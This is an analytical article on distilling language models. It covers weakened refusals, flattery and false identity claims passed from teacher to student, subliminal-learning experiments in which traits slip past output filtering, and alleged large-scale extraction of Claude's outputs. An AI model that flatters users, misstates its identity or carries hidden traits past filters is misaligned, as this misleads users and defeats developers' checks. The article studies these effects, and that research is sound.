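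Training with human feedback doesn't guarantee robustly safe behaviour either. Meta used human preferences to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet further training on school mathematics weakened its refusals. Refusals may therefore be shallow in the teacher as well as in the model that copies it.

### False confidence, flattery and mistaken identity

A student model can also pick up traits its makers don't want, as the Berkeley models did with ChatGPT's authoritative tone. Gudibande and colleagues warn more generally that imitation passes on a teacher's weaknesses and biases.

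Flattery should pass to a student in the same way. If preference training has made a teacher tend to agree with its users, its replies will show this, and SFT on those replies will make the student more likely to agree too. This prediction follows from the training loss, not from an experiment on imitation models. A developer who collects new preferences could penalize flattery, but an imitator would first have to notice it in the data.

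A student may even claim to be its teacher. When ChatGPT tells a user that OpenAI created it, a student trained on that conversation learns to say the same thing, which is false for the student. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. A model can also learn this claim from ChatGPT conversations in its pretraining text, so it doesn't prove deliberate imitation.

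### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can filter out false identities and flattery if they can find them in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect that such filtering would miss, which they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates text unrelated to the trait, and a student model trained on that text sometimes acquires the trait.

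Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a teacher that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a student with SFT on 10,000 of the remaining replies, leaving out the instruction about the animal. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

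In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving copy of itself, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same starting model, or from closely matched ones. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose both begin with parameters $\theta_0$, and training gives the teacher its trait by shifting them by a small amount $\Delta$. On an unrelated prompt, the teacher's output changes by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each parameter affects the output. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is

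$$\Delta^\top \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the prompt is unrelated to the trait. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation applies only loosely to the animal experiments, where the teacher got its trait from a prompt. It also doesn't show whether the student will move far enough to change its answers.

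Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning often doesn't occur. The strength of the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA update, which limits how many independent directions the update can have. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, an update of rank 8 has only 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32, almost gone at rank 512, and absent when the team trained all the parameters. Some animals never produced an effect, and Llama 3.1 never showed one. Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes those models for customers.

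The student models of 2023 started from LLaMA, not from ChatGPT's base model, so they were unlikely to acquire ChatGPT's traits in this way. The risk is higher when a company distils one version of its own model into another. Even if the company removes every harmful sentence from the teacher's output, the student could still acquire an unwanted trait, though this may not happen in every training run.

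The trait that a student picked up through subliminal learning, apparently without any examples of the behaviour, was strongly tied to the context of the training. The Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the same system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) was used in training and in the test. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9%. A developer who tests a distilled model with only one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears with another.

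## How much today's open models owe to copying

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. Moonshot planned to make K3 open-weight, meaning anyone could download its parameters. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's best answers, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

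This resembles Vicuna on a larger scale, but Vicuna was LLaMA with one more day of training. Moonshot and its main Chinese competitors pretrain their own base models and run their own reinforcement learning, so even if open models have nearly caught up, copying may not be the reason.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months and 7 points, so open models haven't been catching up on this measure. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models, open or closed, have been an average of seven months behind US ones since 2023,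 with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months.

A developer can train a model towards well-known benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter. So when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it included tests that developers could not have prepared for. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows some of the percentages behind that estimate. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used.

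| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

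V4 kept up with Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests. To combine the results, CAISI assumed that model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

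CAISI has a national interest in the comparison, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. Other evidence also points to a lag longer than four months. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because some outside companies that host open models run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 by running the model itself.

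The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI ran a narrower test, of Kimi K3's hacking ability, for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 also tried to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, but never gained full control in 41 attempts, while the best US models did so in 20. These preliminary results show that K3 trails the best US models at hacking, but not how it compares in other fields.

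A lag of four to eight months is small given the difference in resources. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Copying could explain how companies with smaller budgets stay close. They may also use their computers more efficiently, or reproduce ideas from published research and from researchers who change employers.

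### Accusations and replies

OpenAI wrote to a US House committee in February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). It said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees, who had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. In testimony to Congress that April, Mahmood (2026) went further and described R1 as the product of a distillation attack. He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model, but using external data doesn't by itself show a secret campaign.

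Later in February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude by three companies: more than 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax mainly sought coding and tool use, while some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it acted as a reward model. If so, DeepSeek was collecting Claude's judgements as well as its text.

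Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This would be strong evidence of deliberate collection, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic published no logs. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues in the same post that progress by Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but it doesn't measure how much. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June and called it the largest known case.

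In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI endorsed the strongest version of the claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the data collection, which is weak support because a company can collect a great deal of data and still owe most of its progress to something else.

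The agencies' dates also contain a mistake. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had released R1 that January. Its later updates to R1 and V3 might explain part of the list, but nobody could have copied Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The mistake doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to treat the details as established.

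The accused companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its pretraining data contained OpenAI answers, which could explain some resemblance without a deliberate campaign. Z.ai did not immediately respond to an accusation from Anthropic in October. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai said that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

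Z.ai's account fits both explanations, because copied answers and a company's own reinforcement learning are both used in post-training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives Z.ai's skill as the simplest explanation, and notes that the group behind Z.ai has been releasing language models since 2021.

The accusers have given specific, plausible reasons to believe that these companies collected American models' outputs on a large scale, but they haven't published the evidence needed to verify the numbers or shown how much better the resulting models became. Sokhansanj argued that policymakers should ask how much the copying helped before they restrict models further.

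### From exchanges to tokens

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on the day of Anthropic's post, Lambert tried to estimate the scale of the copying. He calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax together would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. The SFT dataset for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable, so the copied data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

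Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Usable tokens per exchange | DeepSeek | Moonshot and MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 billion | 16 billion |
| 5,355 (average sample for R1's students) | 0.8 billion | 88 billion |
| 10,000 (Lambert's lower figure) | 1.5 billion | 164 billion |
| 25,000 (Lambert's higher figure) | 3.8 billion | 410 billion |

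The lowest row may be realistic for work with tools. A program that uses a model as an agent typically resends the whole conversation in each exchange. Suppose a task takes 20 exchanges and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens and the last 20,000, for an average of 10,500, which fits Lambert's assumption. But the task has produced only 20,000 tokens of new text, or 1,000 per exchange.

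Laboratories also don't train on everything they collect. Lambert says that much of what people call distillation is using a model to clean up existing data, which can take many tokens to produce a few good ones. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and the companies may have used other American models too. Ho roughly estimates 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone, which implies about 7,700 per exchange.

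Even the lowest estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax is almost four times the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train small models on R1's outputs. The two companies probably had enough data for a large effect, if the data was good and they used it well.

Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek to be negligible because 150,000 samples are few for a modern training run. But even a small number of samples can matter, since a few thousand traces had already helped DeepSeek's own base model a great deal. A better reason to expect little effect is that by 2026 DeepSeek could already produce such traces itself, so it had less to gain from someone else's.

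### What copied data contributes to a finished model

In August, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that labs use copied data mainly for SFT or midtraining (a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning), to give a model a first version of a skill. They then generate more data with their own model, filter it and run a great deal of reinforcement learning. He thinks copying helps most when a model enters a new field where American labs are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

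Reinforcement learning limits the use of copied text because the model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and a laboratory can't replace them with Claude's answers. Lambert argues that copying accounts for a smaller share of a model's performance now that laboratories have expanded this stage. Multi-teacher distillation adds another stage, in which the model learns from a company's own specialist models.

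Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, made a similar case in June 2026. He calls copied data a "cold start" and attributes the big improvements to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He thinks Chinese laboratories that lost access to American models could have their own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the best attempts, or pay experts to write solutions. American laboratories already buy such solutions from companies like Scale and Mercor, which he regards as distilling from people. He prefers copying from models because it is far cheaper. He says Zyphra does this too, so he knows the practice first-hand but has an interest in defending it.

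His main evidence is R1-Zero, which shows that a laboratory can skip the cold start. It is less clear that a laboratory can avoid copied text altogether, because the pretraining data for R1-Zero's base model included OpenAI answers.

Both writers are too quick to judge how much a laboratory would lose without copied data by how much each training stage contributes. A small set of traces can give reinforcement learning its first successes to reward and save weeks of searching, even if almost all of the later improvement comes from the model's own attempts. That saving could matter a lot to a company trying to stay only a few months behind its rivals. The think tank CNAS (2026) likewise argues that developers who use American models' responses at each stage of training improve faster and further than they would alone.

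A teacher can also influence reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do. Millidge's description leaves this out because it covers only tasks where a program checks the answer. Lambert considers it, but thinks the alleged exchanges were too few for more than an experiment, and that the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders throughout a long training run.

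Ho guesses that copying a stronger model cuts the computing needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Models distilled from R1 matched the science scores of ordinary models that had used several times as much pretraining, and the saving in mathematics was far larger. Olmo 3 outperformed other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its makers used other methods besides distillation, so Ho treats that sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's share. If copying cut the computing needed threefold, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing would perform as though it had about a third. Ho stresses that the evidence is patchy, but if his guess is right, copying is an important advantage without being the main source of a model's ability.

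Such general estimates are hard to apply to a single model like Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher because it came out too late. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the writer scaling01 puts the gap between the two releases at 37 days. If MiniMax really switched to a new Claude model within a day, Moonshot could have collected data from Fable 5 in that time and used it for some late training, but it would have had little time for the long process of filtering and reinforcement learning that Lambert describes. Both the agencies and Lambert could be right if Moonshot used the data but gained little from it.

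### Why traffic can't settle the question

A record of a company's requests doesn't show what the company did with the answers. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for ordinary software development as well as for distillation. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that some questions from users of Moonshot's Kimi were sent to Claude. Passing on a customer's question is different from collecting a training example, though one exchange could serve both purposes.

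The effect of a training set also depends on the student model. Lambert points out that data from a strong teacher sometimes makes a model worse, and in the OpenThoughts experiments a weaker teacher could produce better students. The same billion tokens might therefore help one laboratory a great deal and another hardly at all.

Chinese models occasionally claim to be Claude, which Lambert attributes to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Claude's reasoning. These claims suggest that some copying took place, but they don't show how much skill the models gained from it.

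The Decoder suggests that unusual weakness at hacking may be another sign that a model was trained on Claude's answers, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and such a model would see few examples. Kimi K3 seems to have this weakness, but Moonshot may have just trained it less on hacking. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, judging its general ability similar to that of a model six months older but its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

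The best test of how much copying contributes would be to train one base model twice with the same reinforcement learning, once with data copied from a stronger model and once without. Only a developer with its own large training system could run this test at the relevant scale, and the companies accused of copying have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders can instead watch what happens when a company loses access to the stronger model.

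### The effect of blocking access

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they can include only the extraction it can detect.

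Reasoning is the right target if Lambert is correct that Claude's answers would be very hard to train on without it. But a reduction of 99% could still leave a useful amount. If distillers were collecting 164 billion reasoning tokens, the low end of Lambert's range, they would be left with between 1.6 and 16 billion. The models distilled from R1 needed about 4 billion. The Tribune also reports that Anthropic says it has blocked trillions of tokens of traffic. That is several times Lambert's highest estimate for the campaigns disclosed in February, though the blocked traffic may include ordinary use.

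It is too early to see any effect of the safeguards on open models. Four days after Anthropic's announcement, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking. The estimate rests on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, before the announcement. UK AISI had earlier put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the slightly longer lag in October isn't a sign that the safeguards worked.

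Later models could provide better evidence if researchers compare companies that relied on Claude with companies that did not. Suppose the first group's lag grows from six months to nine, while the second group's grows from six to seven. Losing access to Claude might then explain two of the first group's three extra months, and something that affects both groups, such as a chip shortage, might explain the other month. Epoch's estimates of the lag for Chinese models have ranged from 4 to 14 months, so a convincing result would need several models from each group.

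A longer lag would be easier to interpret than an unchanged one. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept pace without Claude, they might never have depended on copying, or they might have saved enough data or found another teacher model. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can copy them from that developer. Lambert adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model and that open models may be easier to learn from.
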